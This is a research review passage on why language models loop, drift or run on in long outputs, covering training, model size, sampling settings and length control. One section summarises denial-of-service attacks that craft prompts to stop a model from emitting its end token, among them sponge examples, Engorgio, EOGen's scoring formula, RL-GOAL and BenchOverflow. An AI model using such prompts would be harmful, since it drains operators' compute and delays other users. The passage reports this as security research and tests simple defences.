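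Newer models show the same effect. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences repeated up to 200 times. The typical probability of the next repeated token rose steeply over the first few copies and then more slowly in most models. After 200 copies it was at least 99.75%. At 99.75%, a model would complete another copy of a 20-token sentence about 95% of the time.

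Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, also found that probabilities rose with each cycle. But the model began identical loops with high confidence in natural text and with low confidence when examples in the prompt had led it to repeat, so more than one mechanism may cause repetition.

Results from speech models support the idea that loops grow out of a model's earlier output. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and talk at the same time. In one of them, the word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop started. The researchers also inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before. The more times they inserted it, the more often two models said it over the next 20 seconds.

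The effect of repeating a word eventually levels off or reverses. In *When More Becomes Less* (2026), researchers repeated a word and measured its probability one clause after the repeated block. In all 13 models, the probability rose and then fell back by the 30th copy. Directly after the block, it rose and levelled off in the three models tested. A text that gets past the repetition may therefore be more likely to continue normally.

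Self-reinforcement is also a better explanation of why loops continue than of how often they start. Chen and Wang let models write up to 3,000 tokens at each model's recommended settings. When asked for prose, Qwen3-4B never looped and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its answers. When asked for structured text such as tables and lists, Qwen looped in 21% of its answers and Llama in 16%. The type of text therefore matters as well as its length. Sampling settings can also determine whether a loop can end, and other researchers have traced loops in reasoning models to errors in what the models learned.

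Larger models seem to resist loops for longer. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompts designed to cause loops and found that small models collapsed earlier and more often. Once a loop formed, some of the model's attention became fixed on the repeated text at the end of the answer. The tests used greedy decoding and stopped at 2,500 tokens, so they can't show whether larger models avoid loops or only enter them later.

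### The "cognitive fatigue" study

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, tried to detect this kind of decline while a model is writing. They use "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy and don't suggest that models get tired. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals that a program can read at each token:

- Attention to the prompt: how much weight the model gives to the opening part of the request.
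- Drift: the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.
- Entropy: how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means that it strongly favours a few of them.

The program turns each signal into a penalty from 0 to 1. The index is the weighted sum of these penalties, with weights of 0.40 for attention, 0.25 for drift and 0.35 for entropy. Entropy between 3.8 and 5.0 carries no penalty. For example, if attention to the prompt is 0.1, its penalty is 0.9. If drift has reached its maximum and entropy is 1.9, half the lower limit, their penalties are 1 and 0.5. The index is then 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.175, or about 0.79.

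The study covered nine openly available models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of OPT, Falcon and Llama 2. Most of the tests used a separate model, OPT-2.7B, which wrote 27,405 answers to questions from three datasets. No answer could exceed 120 tokens.

The index correlated strongly with the share of repeated text, at 0.82 to 0.86 on the three datasets, although the study's abstract gives 0.94. The researchers also scored how well the index and its components identified the most repetitive answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The index scored 0.976, entropy alone 0.954, and drift alone 0.929. Attention alone scored 0.307, worse than guessing, although it has the largest weight in the index.

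The index was much worse at predicting failure in advance. With only the first 20 tokens, the correlations fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. The strong results come from whole answers, in which the repetition has already happened. Repetition also lowers entropy, so the index partly measures what it is supposed to predict. Marwah and colleagues say they have validated it only for repetition, not for factual errors or failures to follow instructions.

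The index may also rise in a healthy answer. Attention is a fixed total that the model divides among all earlier tokens, so the prompt's share tends to shrink as the answer grows. An answer that moves on to a new subject will also drift from its starting state. The mean index was above 0.8 on all three datasets, and the study's alarm threshold is 0.5, so a typical answer would probably set off the alarm. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, too early for the answer's length to explain it.

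Most of the models drifted at similar rates despite their different sizes, and Marwah and colleagues concluded that larger models stay coherent while drifting. This is the study's best support for the claim that scale doesn't remove drift. But the models came from different families with different training, and the largest was far behind current systems.

An earlier demonstration, *Chatsparent* (2026), used the same signals to trigger corrections during writing and reported better reliability on questions that require several facts. Marwah and colleagues still list showing that such corrections help as future work.

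### What the view predicts

If long generation is unstable by nature, the error rate should keep rising with length. A growing number of errors isn't enough. *Lost in Stories* (2026), for instance, found that contradictions in generated stories increased roughly in line with length, as they would at a constant error rate. If the rate climbs early and then levels off, as the DNA experiment suggests, either models can recover or the effect of length is limited.

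If long generation is unstable by its nature, the error rate should rise with length in every task, including those in which the model has plenty left to write and can complete each part of the answer separately. One kind of long task with a flat error rate would count against this general claim, even if quality fell steeply in other tasks.

If this view is right, larger models should show the same decline at greater lengths. The Pauli test fit this prediction when the researchers ignored errors in the answer's overall phase. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash got half the problems right at 39 items, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro got half right at 94. A large model whose error rate stayed flat up to its output cap would be hard to reconcile with the view.

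On this view, an attack causes errors only by making the answer longer, so an answer that an attack stretches to 2,000 tokens should have about the same error rate as a 2,000-token answer that a user asked for on a similar task.

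## The view that training, model size and settings are to blame

Language models all write one token at a time, but they differ greatly in how well they write long answers. Given the same mathematics problems and the same decoding method, one model gets stuck in a repetition loop in three quarters of its answers and another in one answer out of 25. Researchers who think the weakness can be fixed therefore attribute it to differences between models, not to writing one token at a time.

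On this view, repetition feeds on itself once it starts, but models don't have to make the errors that start it, and those errors could be smaller. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only how a model is trained, because comparisons between different models usually mix several causes.

### Which reasoning models get stuck

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied loops in nine openly available reasoning models. They used 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and let each response run up to 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if some span of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. This strict definition is meant to exclude harmless repetition. When they counted any 10-token span that appeared 10 times, one model's share of looping responses rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly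 all of the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model needed repeatedly.

With greedy decoding, all nine models looped, and within each family the smaller ones looped more. Among three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning), the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, the 7-billion one in 49% and the 32-billion one in 37%. In another family, a 1.5-billion model distilled from QwQ-32B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%.

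A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher, so the student's extra loops must come from errors in what it learned. Pipis and colleagues call these "errors in learning" and consider them a key cause of looping.

They also took one response in which the student had got stuck, cut it off just before the final loop, and had each model continue it with greedy decoding. The student looped in all five attempts. The teacher looped in none of its five and made good progress, though not every attempt reached the right answer. When the researchers drew 50 random continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 identified a key insight into the problem in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. This is a single problem, but it shows that a stronger model can recover from text that leaves a weaker one looping.

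The type of training matters too. The ordinary chat versions of the Qwen and Phi-4 models barely looped, while their reasoning versions looped a lot. Chains of reasoning contain a lot of restating, checking and starting again, so a model trained on them has many chances to learn to loop. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, made little difference to Phi-4's reasoning model. It looped in 43% of responses before and 45% after.

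### How a hard step becomes a loop

An error in learning can produce a loop. Suppose a student model is partway through a proof and can either take the next logical step or repeat something it has already worked out. In the teacher's writing, the next step follows 70% of the time and a repetition 30%. Repetition is easy to learn because the material is already in the text, but the right next step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of five possible steps is right.

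Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the training text. If the student can't tell five kinds of problem apart, it has to use the same probabilities for all of them, and it does best by matching how often each step occurs overall. Each of the five steps is right for only one kind of problem, so each gets 0.7/5, or 0.14. The repetition is equally common in all five kinds, so it keeps its 0.3.

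Greedy decoding then picks the repetition, though with the teacher's probabilities it would pick the right step. If the student's probabilities stay the same after the repetition, it repeats itself again. If the repetition has probability p and the student cannot tell n steps apart, each step gets (1 − p)/n. With p at 0.3, two such steps would get 0.35 each, so greedy decoding would pick one of them, but three would get only about 0.23 each, so it would pick the repetition.

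Temperature changes how long the student stays stuck. In the five-step example, the chance of repeating is 90% at a temperature of 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. Twenty repetitions in a row would happen about 12% of the time at 0.2 and almost never at 0.5 or 1.

However, a higher temperature gives the student no new information about which step is right. At a temperature of 1, the student takes the right step on only 14% of its attempts, compared with 70% for the teacher. If every wrong step leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts on average to take the right step, and the teacher needs 1.4. The student no longer loops, but its answer is much longer than it should be.

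### Training a model to loop, and not to

Pipis and colleagues tested this explanation on a small maze-like puzzle. Five paths lead out from a junction, and one reaches the goal. Choosing a path at the junction is hard to learn, but every other point has only one way forward. They trained a model with about 85 million parameters from scratch on example walks that, at each point, moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

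With greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It solved 5.5% of the mazes, well below the 20% it would get by guessing a path. On mazes with shorter paths, where the right choice is easier to learn, it rarely looped, and it solved nearly all of them.

Raising the temperature removed most of the loops but left the answers too long. In a version where the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model's answers at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times the 24.6 a perfect learner would need. The model solved 72% of these mazes, while the teacher solved nearly all. The students among the real reasoning models also wrote longer answers than their teacher, even at temperatures where loops were rare.

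Loops also appeared in an experiment where nothing was hard to learn. Each training walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end, and went back to the start if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2, but the trained model was slightly off and tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy decoding, this small bias led to loops. The model went down its most visited path about 12 times on average and solved 44% of the mazes. At higher temperatures it solved about 99%, with answers no longer than the teacher's.

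Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks to slightly favour paths not yet tried. A model trained on these walks solved every maze with greedy decoding and never went down the same path twice. Because they had not changed the decoding method or the way the model writes, this is strong evidence that better training examples can remove a loop, at least in a simple setting.

Even the tendency of repetition to reinforce itself depended on the training data. When one in a thousand training walks consisted only of a loop, the model's probability of returning to the start rose toward 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

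The maze results come from a corrected version of the study. An error in the original code had affected the training, so the researchers retrained the models and updated their figures. The main conclusions held, and the error did not affect the tests on existing reasoning models.

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Huayang Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on collections of text sorted by how repetitive they were. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. Blocking some of the model's attention to repeated words during training reduced the repetition, which suggests that the repetitive data caused it. But the experiment used only GPT-2, and Li and colleagues said that nobody had measured how much a model's design and size contribute.

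### Hard problems and large models

The strongest evidence against this view from Pipis and colleagues is that models looped more on hard problems. They ranked the AIME problems by how often each model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest under greedy decoding. The 1.5-billion-parameter student from the second family looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. The researchers suggest that any model, however large, may loop if the problem is hard enough, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, better training would only move loops to harder problems.

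The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Pipis and colleagues' preliminary explanation is that the models reached the answer more often on easy problems, so they had more chances to get stuck this way. This suggests that a loop can come from a habit picked up in training as well as from a hard problem.

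The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) tested open and commercial models of many sizes and found no significant link between looping and either size or distillation. Unlike the tests by Pipis and colleagues, most of its tests didn't use greedy decoding, and one of its benchmarks was designed to provoke loops. It also compared models from many families. Size may matter among models that share the same training but be a poor guide across models that don't, which would make training the more important cause.

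However, having more parameters doesn't reliably prevent loops, and bigger models can do worse. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that the most rigid loops were most visible in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Lists that gave the same answer for several entries were most visible in the two smallest models and the 26-billion-parameter model.

### When the settings ruin a long answer

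Low temperatures encourage loops, and high ones can turn long answers into nonsense. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 29 downloadable models with 1 to 122 billion parameters, comparing rules that limit which tokens a program may draw from, including top-p.

Their most dramatic results came from agents fixing real software bugs at a temperature of 2. Three Qwen3.5 models fixed none of 100 bugs with top-p, but 46, 62 and 53 with a rule called top-nσ. The models and tasks were the same, so the difference came from how tokens were chosen.

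Top-p can let in unsuitable tokens at high temperatures because most programs apply the temperature first and remove unlikely tokens afterwards. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so it takes many more tokens to reach the threshold. At one point in a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 allowed 4 tokens at a temperature of 1 and 51,845 at a temperature of 2. Nearly all of the extra tokens made no sense in that sentence.

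Top-nσ avoids this by using the raw scores, or logits. It keeps every token whose score is within n standard deviations of the highest. Temperature divides all the scores by the same number, which scales the standard deviation and the gaps between scores equally, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

Roush and colleagues also reversed the usual order by choosing the allowed tokens before applying the temperature. Three of the other rules then maintained their quality at temperatures up to 3, with scores of 4.1 to 4.6 out of 10, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 in the usual order. Top-p improved only partly, because it allows some unlikely tokens even at a temperature of 1.

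Researchers made ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction by switching off the end token, and an AI judge graded passages along the way. At a temperature of 1, quality fell from about 5 out of 10 at the start to about 2.5 at the end under every rule that removed unlikely tokens. Good settings didn't prevent the decline, which is evidence against blaming settings alone. But because the models couldn't stop, many of them may have kept writing after the story was finished.

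The models did much better when they could stop by themselves. Nine models answered requests for at least 2,000 words at a temperature of 1. Under the rules that removed unlikely tokens, 90% to 93% of the answers didn't end in a loop and scored at least 6 out of 10 for coherence in every passage. This shows that most answers of moderate length hold up at ordinary settings, but it doesn't show whether answers of 16,000 tokens would.

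### Teaching a model to write more than 2,000 words

In 2024, models usually failed at long answers by writing too little. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None wrote much more than about 2,000 words, although their output caps allowed more. Almost none of the texts were repetitive. The researchers suspected that the models had never learned to write anything longer.

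The LongWriter paper tested whether the length of the example answers used in training limits how much a model writes. It started with 180,000 examples and made three training sets by removing answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. It then trained a separate copy of GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on each set. The longest texts these models wrote were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. The models had all been trained on much longer documents earlier, but that hadn't taught them to write long answers.

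The 2,000-word limit removed only 0.1% of the examples, or about 180 answers. Having so few longer examples helps explain why so many models stopped at around the same length. Developers often train new models on answers written by older ones, so the limit can pass from one model to the next.

To produce longer training examples, Bai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o plan each text paragraph by paragraph, then write each paragraph in order, given the earlier ones. They added 6,000 of these texts, each 2,000 to 32,000 words long, to the training examples.

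GLM-4-9B could then write more than 10,000 words. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, its score for matching the requested length rose from 0 to 80 out of 100, and its quality score, given by GPT-4o, rose from 72 to 77. Its quality was still higher on short requests, with a score of 86 on those for fewer than 500 words.

How training weights each token also mattered. If every example answer counts equally, each token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the influence of a token in a 100-token answer. Bai and colleagues found that this made long texts worse, so they gave every token equal weight.

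Long examples alone weren't enough. In a separate test, the researchers took 6,000 long texts from the data used early in training and had a model write a request that each one might answer. Training on these pairs left the score for matching long requests at 0. The researchers blamed messy web pages and requests that didn't resemble those of real users.

These experiments are good evidence that training determines how long an answer a model will write. They are weaker evidence about whether the text stays good, because a model that stops at 2,000 words produces no later text to judge. Training for length can also go wrong. LongWriter-Zero, a later model, was trained using reinforcement learning with rewards for length, quality and formatting. When another team later tested it on fiction, it wrote more than twice the requested number of words on average and repeated itself heavily.

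### One model trained four ways

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a small model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, to write long stories well. They used 1,388 human-written stories from published anthologies, none longer than 4,000 words.

The training method was a form of reinforcement learning. For each story prompt, the model wrote five stories, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored them on a detailed list of strengths and flaws. Training made the better stories more likely and the worse ones less likely. It also penalised repetition and stories that missed the requested length. The researchers added the human story to each group as a sixth example, so the model always had a good story to learn from even when its own five were much alike. Training cost less than $500.

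They tested the result on 180 new prompts that asked for stories of up to 12,000 words, three times the longest story in the training data. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released earlier in 2026, scored all the stories on a scale from −159 to 108 without seeing the requested lengths. The table shows the average score for each requested length and, for the longest group, the share of the requested length that the model wrote.

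| Writer | 1,000–2,000 words | 3,000–4,000 | 6,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 | Words written ÷ words requested, longest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 66.4 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 71.4 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 66.3 | 59.5 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 1.09 |
| POLARIS-9B | 57.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 | 44.1 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 40.9 | 31.3 | −1.2 | −11.8 | 0.88 |
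| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.6 | 47.8 | 34.5 | 24.6 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.0 | 54.1 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 0.36 |
| LongWriter-Zero-32B | 10.4 | −33.7 | −32.9 | −41.2 | 1.03 |

Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model's score fell by 52.7 points between the shortest and longest requests. After training, it fell by 13.6 points, even though its training included no stories of the longer lengths. That is close to the 12.8-point drop of Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from Anthropic. Part of the improvement at long lengths comes from writing less, since the trained model, POLARIS-9B, produced about 7,200 words when asked for 10,000.

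The researchers also trained two other versions of the same model on the same story collection. One learned by directly imitating the human stories. It scored −71.2 on the longest requests, compared with −11.8 for the original model, and wrote four times as much as it should have on the shortest. The other used reinforcement learning without the human story in each group, and scored 37.7 on the longest requests, compared with 44.1 for POLARIS-9B. All four models had the same size and basic design, so these large differences come from training. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller gap between 37.7 and 44.1 could be partly chance.

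POLARIS is also evidence that better models still decline as the requested length grows. GPT-5.4 wrote the best short stories, but its score was 15 points lower on the longest requests than on the shortest, and 20 points below its peak. Most open models did worse, in different ways. Qwen3.5-9B wrote roughly as much as requested, but its quality fell sharply. LongWriter-Zero ran on and repeated itself. When asked for the longest stories, Gemma 4 31B kept most of its quality by writing only about a third of the requested length.

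The scoring may exaggerate the decline, because the judge subtracts points for flaws and a longer story has more room for them. But human stories didn't lose points as they got longer, so length alone doesn't seem to force the score down. The human stories matched their prompts unusually well, because the researchers wrote the prompts by working backwards from the stories, but they had this advantage at every length.

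A different scoring method gave a smaller decline. On EQ-Bench Longform, a list of 12 qualities scored by the same judge, GPT-5.4 fell from 80.8 on the shortest requests to 77.0 on the longest, where it scored about the same as the human stories (77.1). POLARIS-9B fell from 64.2 to 54.3, and the original 9-billion-parameter model from 54.5 to 30.3. Training therefore reduced the decline on both measures, but the best model's decline ranged from slight to substantial, depending on the measure.

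GPT-5.4 also judged its own stories. In a smaller comparison on the EQ-Bench list, two Gemini models rated the human stories higher than GPT-5.4's, while GPT-5.4 rated its own higher. Self-judging affects the ranking of writers more than how much each one declines with length. People preferred POLARIS-9B to the original model in 67.5% of comparisons, but on other prompts, so this doesn't confirm the results for the longest stories.

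The stories' consistency followed a similar pattern. Between requests of up to 4,000 words and those of 8,000 to 12,000, the judge's penalty for contradictions, confused viewpoints and similar faults rose by 72% for the original model and 31% for POLARIS-9B. But errors don't always become more frequent with length. *ConWriter* (2026) counted consistency errors relative to story length and found that some strong models made fewer at a length setting of 12K than at 3K. The paper still treats length as a general risk, and notes that a few errors can look less serious when they are spread over a longer text.

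### Tests of the newest models

Developers have released several generations of stronger models since POLARIS, and they say that better training has made models better at long work. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to include only the context that matters in the documents it writes, without repeating information the task doesn't need. The announcement gives no measurement of how much repetition remains.

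Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 can work productively for several days, but its customer guide describes some problems in long sessions. The model's writing can become hard to follow, with dense shorthand and references to reasoning that the user never saw. It may also stop work early, most often when the software shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown and adding a few sentences of style instructions. If these changes work as well as the company says, at least some of the decline in long sessions depends on the instructions a model receives.

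Independent tests of models released since September 2026 show fast progress on long tasks. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested models as agents on long engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 29.1% on average, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 54.6%. Their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2%. This two-month jump supports the view that weakness on long tasks shrinks as models improve, but an agent's score can rise without any change in how well the model writes a single long text.

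*MA-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring long writing. It asked models for planning briefs of up to 3,000 words, then repeated the test without the limit. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the correlation across models between average length and score rose from 0.26 to 0.70. Models that wrote longer briefs tended to score higher, so there was no sign that length was hurting them. But the score rewards covering the points on a checklist, and a longer brief can cover more of them even if its mistakes become more frequent.

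Neither benchmark shows how well the newest models write near their output caps. The longest stories requested in POLARIS were 12,000 words, roughly a seventh of what a 128,000-token cap allows. GPT-5.4's score had already begun to fall by that length, and the two sides disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would hold steady from there up to the cap.

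## The view that the weakness is in stopping, not in writing

Researchers who study the running costs of AI systems tend to think that a model can write good text and still stop in the wrong place. In their view, poor control of length is the weakness that carries over from the small chatbots of 2023 to larger models. An answer that runs on wastes money and computing time and can slow the service for other people, but the text need not be any worse.

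Security researchers distinguish attacks on integrity, which make a system produce wrong output, from attacks on availability, which make it slow, expensive or unreachable. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on availability and points out that many leave the output unchanged, often by design, so a check on quality may miss them. One attack it describes plants text in the material that a programming model looks up before writing code. This made the model's output 3 to 10 times longer, but the output retained a pass rate of 95% to 99%.

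The 2023 scores fit this view, since the longer replies seem to have kept most of what the short ones got right.

### Attacks on running costs, 2020 to 2024

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, presented what they believed was the first attack of this kind on machine-learning models. They searched for inputs that make a model use as much energy and time as possible. Their program started from random strings, kept the tenth that used the most energy or time, recombined and altered those, and repeated the process. In language models, the resulting inputs increased energy use and response times by up to about 30 times. Part of the increase came from the input, because unfamiliar strings break into more tokens than ordinary words, and part came from longer output.

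On Microsoft's Azure translation service, inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. Translations that long are bad for such short inputs, so excess length and bad output occurred together. But inputs evolved from random strings may have no good translation of any length. Shumailov and colleagues recommended that operators plan for a model's worst-case energy use instead of its average, and set limits to match.

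Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, applied the idea to the kind of model that runs chatbots. They used the models' internals to craft 32-token prompts. Their main objective minimizes the end token's probability, summed over every position in the text. A second objective raises the probability the model assigns to the prompt and its continuation as a single text. On 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the prompts made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer.

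The size of that increase depends on the length limit as well as the attack. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a model called Samantha went from an average of 232 tokens on normal inputs to 944 under attack, a fourfold increase. With a limit of 4,096, it went from 314 to 3,952, nearly a thirteenfold increase. Gu and colleagues conclude that when an attack runs to the limit, the reported multiple mostly reflects the ratio of the limit, which the operator chooses, to the normal answer length.

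The attack also weakened as the temperature rose. At 0.1, 98% of one model's outputs reached the length limit, but at 0.7 only 33% did. The outputs tended to be either very long or very short, because some prompts were confusing and produced only a brief reply to that effect.

Dong and colleagues then set up their own small service and had a few users send the crafted prompts. One such user in ten was enough to make the others wait much longer, because their requests queued behind the long ones. This is good evidence that the attack harms availability. The tests measured length and delay, so they can't show whether the long text was any good.

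### Attacks without access to the model's internals

Most users of a commercial model can only send it prompts and read the replies. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for attackers with this black-box access who also know how the model splits text into tokens. The benchmark measures the over-generation factor, which is the number of tokens a model writes divided by the size of its context window. It also records stalls, in which the model reaches the output cap without producing an end token.

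Their first attacker, EOGen, breeds prompts of three to seven English words. It scores each prompt by the formula

score = L − 2ℓ − 5 × (B − i)

where L is the number of tokens the model wrote, ℓ is the length of the prompt, B is the output cap and i is the position of the end token. The last term disappears if the model never produces an end token. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, a five-word prompt of five tokens scores 16,374 if the model runs to the cap and about −79,000 if it stops after 500 tokens. The search therefore favours prompts that keep the model from stopping, whatever it writes.

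EOGen worked well on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with a context window of 4,096 tokens. Its average over-generation factor was 1.39, compared with 0.27 for ordinary instructions and 0.96 for prompts that asked the model never to stop. On the other two models, it did about as well as random strings of three to seven words, scoring 0.47 against 0.42 on LLaMA-2-7B and 0.49 against 0.50 on DeepSeek-Coder. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to answer questions, and a few stray words give them no obvious place to stop.

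The second attacker, RL-GOAL, had a stronger effect. It is a small neural network that learns by trial and error to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens. With these prefixes, Phi-3-mini's average output rose from 2,687 tokens to 11,061, and its share of stalled runs rose from 2.3% to 46%. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which was trained for conversation, went from 369 tokens to 2,055 but never stalled. Phi-3-mini had also been trained to follow instructions, so such training doesn't guarantee protection.

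Manu and colleagues state that over-generation degrades answers, but the RL-GOAL tests recorded only the length and time of each reply. Much of Phi-3-mini's text ran past the limit of its context window, so that text was probably poor. The benchmark also included no model with at least 30 billion parameters or a context window of at least 32,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about current commercial systems.

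Another result in the survey by Gu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the view that stopping and writing are separate. Attacks that delay the end token become less effective as the output grows. In one comparison, they reached only about 20% of the output cap, while an attack that pushed models into repetition loops reached more than 90%. Degrading a model's text may therefore be the most reliable way to keep it from stopping.

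### Ordinary requests that fill the budget

An attacker may not need specially crafted prompts to make a model write very long answers. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, January 2026), by researchers at the security company DeepKeep, tests plain requests that have this effect. Each of the nine models tested could use up to 5,000 tokens per answer. Three were commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Sonnet), and six were open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

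The researchers defined nine kinds of request, wrote examples of each, and had GPT-4o generate more than 300 requests of each kind. They sent every model 100 requests of each kind, four times each, which gave 3,600 answers per model. For comparison, they used 100 ordinary questions from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chat assistants.

The table shows how each kind of request affects length. The last column gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the nine models, as judged by GPT-5-mini.

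| Kind of request | Example of what it asks for | Effect on length | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit length | 1,200 trivia questions in one answer | Most often ran to the cap | 10–82% |
| Tokenizer stress | Every number up to 10,000 spelled out in words | Often ran to the cap | 7–61% |
| Quotation | The full text of a historical pamphlet | Many very long answers | 5–81% |
| Infinite generation | A poem with no end | Many very long answers | 1–10% |
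| Recursive details | Twenty books with three detailed interpretations each | Many very long answers | 0–24% |
| Change of form | A treaty rewritten as a musical score | Moderate increase | 6–70% |
| Huge lists | Every whole number that fits in 32 bits | Moderate increase | 45–93% |
| Role play | A shipwreck story acted out by the survivors | Moderate increase | 0–1% |
| Step-by-step working | A sum of a million numbers, with every addition shown | Moderate increase | 0–10% |

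Answers to ordinary questions were generally much shorter, but not for every model. GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens. Since no answer could exceed 5,000 tokens, at least 23% of its answers must have passed 1,000. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so some of those tokens were probably reasoning that the user never saw.

Models sometimes wrote long answers even when they refused a request. They usually turned down requests for huge lists in fewer than 1,000 tokens. But with explicit length requests and tokenizer stress, several models, including GPT-5, wrote answers close to the cap that the judge classed as refusals. Some answers included an apology that the task would take too long and a promise of a short version, then ran to several thousand tokens. The judge also counted an answer as a refusal if it did part of the task and avoided the rest, so some of these answers may have been real attempts.

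Most models wrote answers of similar length each time they received the same request. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and the two Llama models were less predictable, and for some requests their answer lengths varied by more than 1,000 tokens between runs. The cap probably makes the other models look more consistent than they are, because four answers cut off at 5,000 tokens have the same length however long they would have become.

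### Obeying a request for too much

A model that writes thousands of tokens when a user asks for 1,200 trivia questions is following instructions. At 25 tokens per question, the full answer would take 30,000 tokens, six times the test's cap, so a model that reaches the cap has started the job and kept going. Feiglin and colleagues counted tokens without considering how many each task needed, so their measure doesn't distinguish following instructions from rambling.

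Other requests have a sensible short answer. A standard formula gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million, 500,000,500,000, in one line, though the user did ask to see every step. About 4.3 billion whole numbers fit in 32 bits, so a model should decline to list them or offer a sample instead. The clearest failures of length control are answers in which the model says it will be brief and then writes for pages, because the length contradicts what the model said.

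The researchers didn't grade the overlong answers for quality, so nobody knows whether the 150th trivia question was as good as the tenth or repeated an earlier one. The test shows that plain requests can run up costs on models larger and newer than the chatbots of 2023, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim that the text stays good.

### One sentence asking for brevity

Feiglin and colleagues also tested a simple defence, adding the sentence "Please provide a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration" to each request. This shortened most models' answers to the requests that provoke overlong output. It worked well against role play and infinite generation but less well against tokenizer stress, perhaps because a list of spelled-out numbers contains nothing to trim.

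They then gave each model the ordinary questions, with and without the reminder. GPT-5-mini judged whether each response answered the question fully, partly, or not at all.

| Model | Mean tokens, without → with reminder | Reduction | Fully answered, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 29% | 93.2% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 64% | 90.2% → 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 92% | 93.2% → 54.8% |
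| Llama 3.1 8B | 465 → 150 | 68% | 62.5% → 47.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 453 → 146 | 68% | 62.0% → 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 454 → 148 | 67% | 64.0% → 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 → 70 | 93% | 78.2% → 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 → 152 | 88% | 85.8% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 796 → 108 | 86% | 88.5% → 54.8% |

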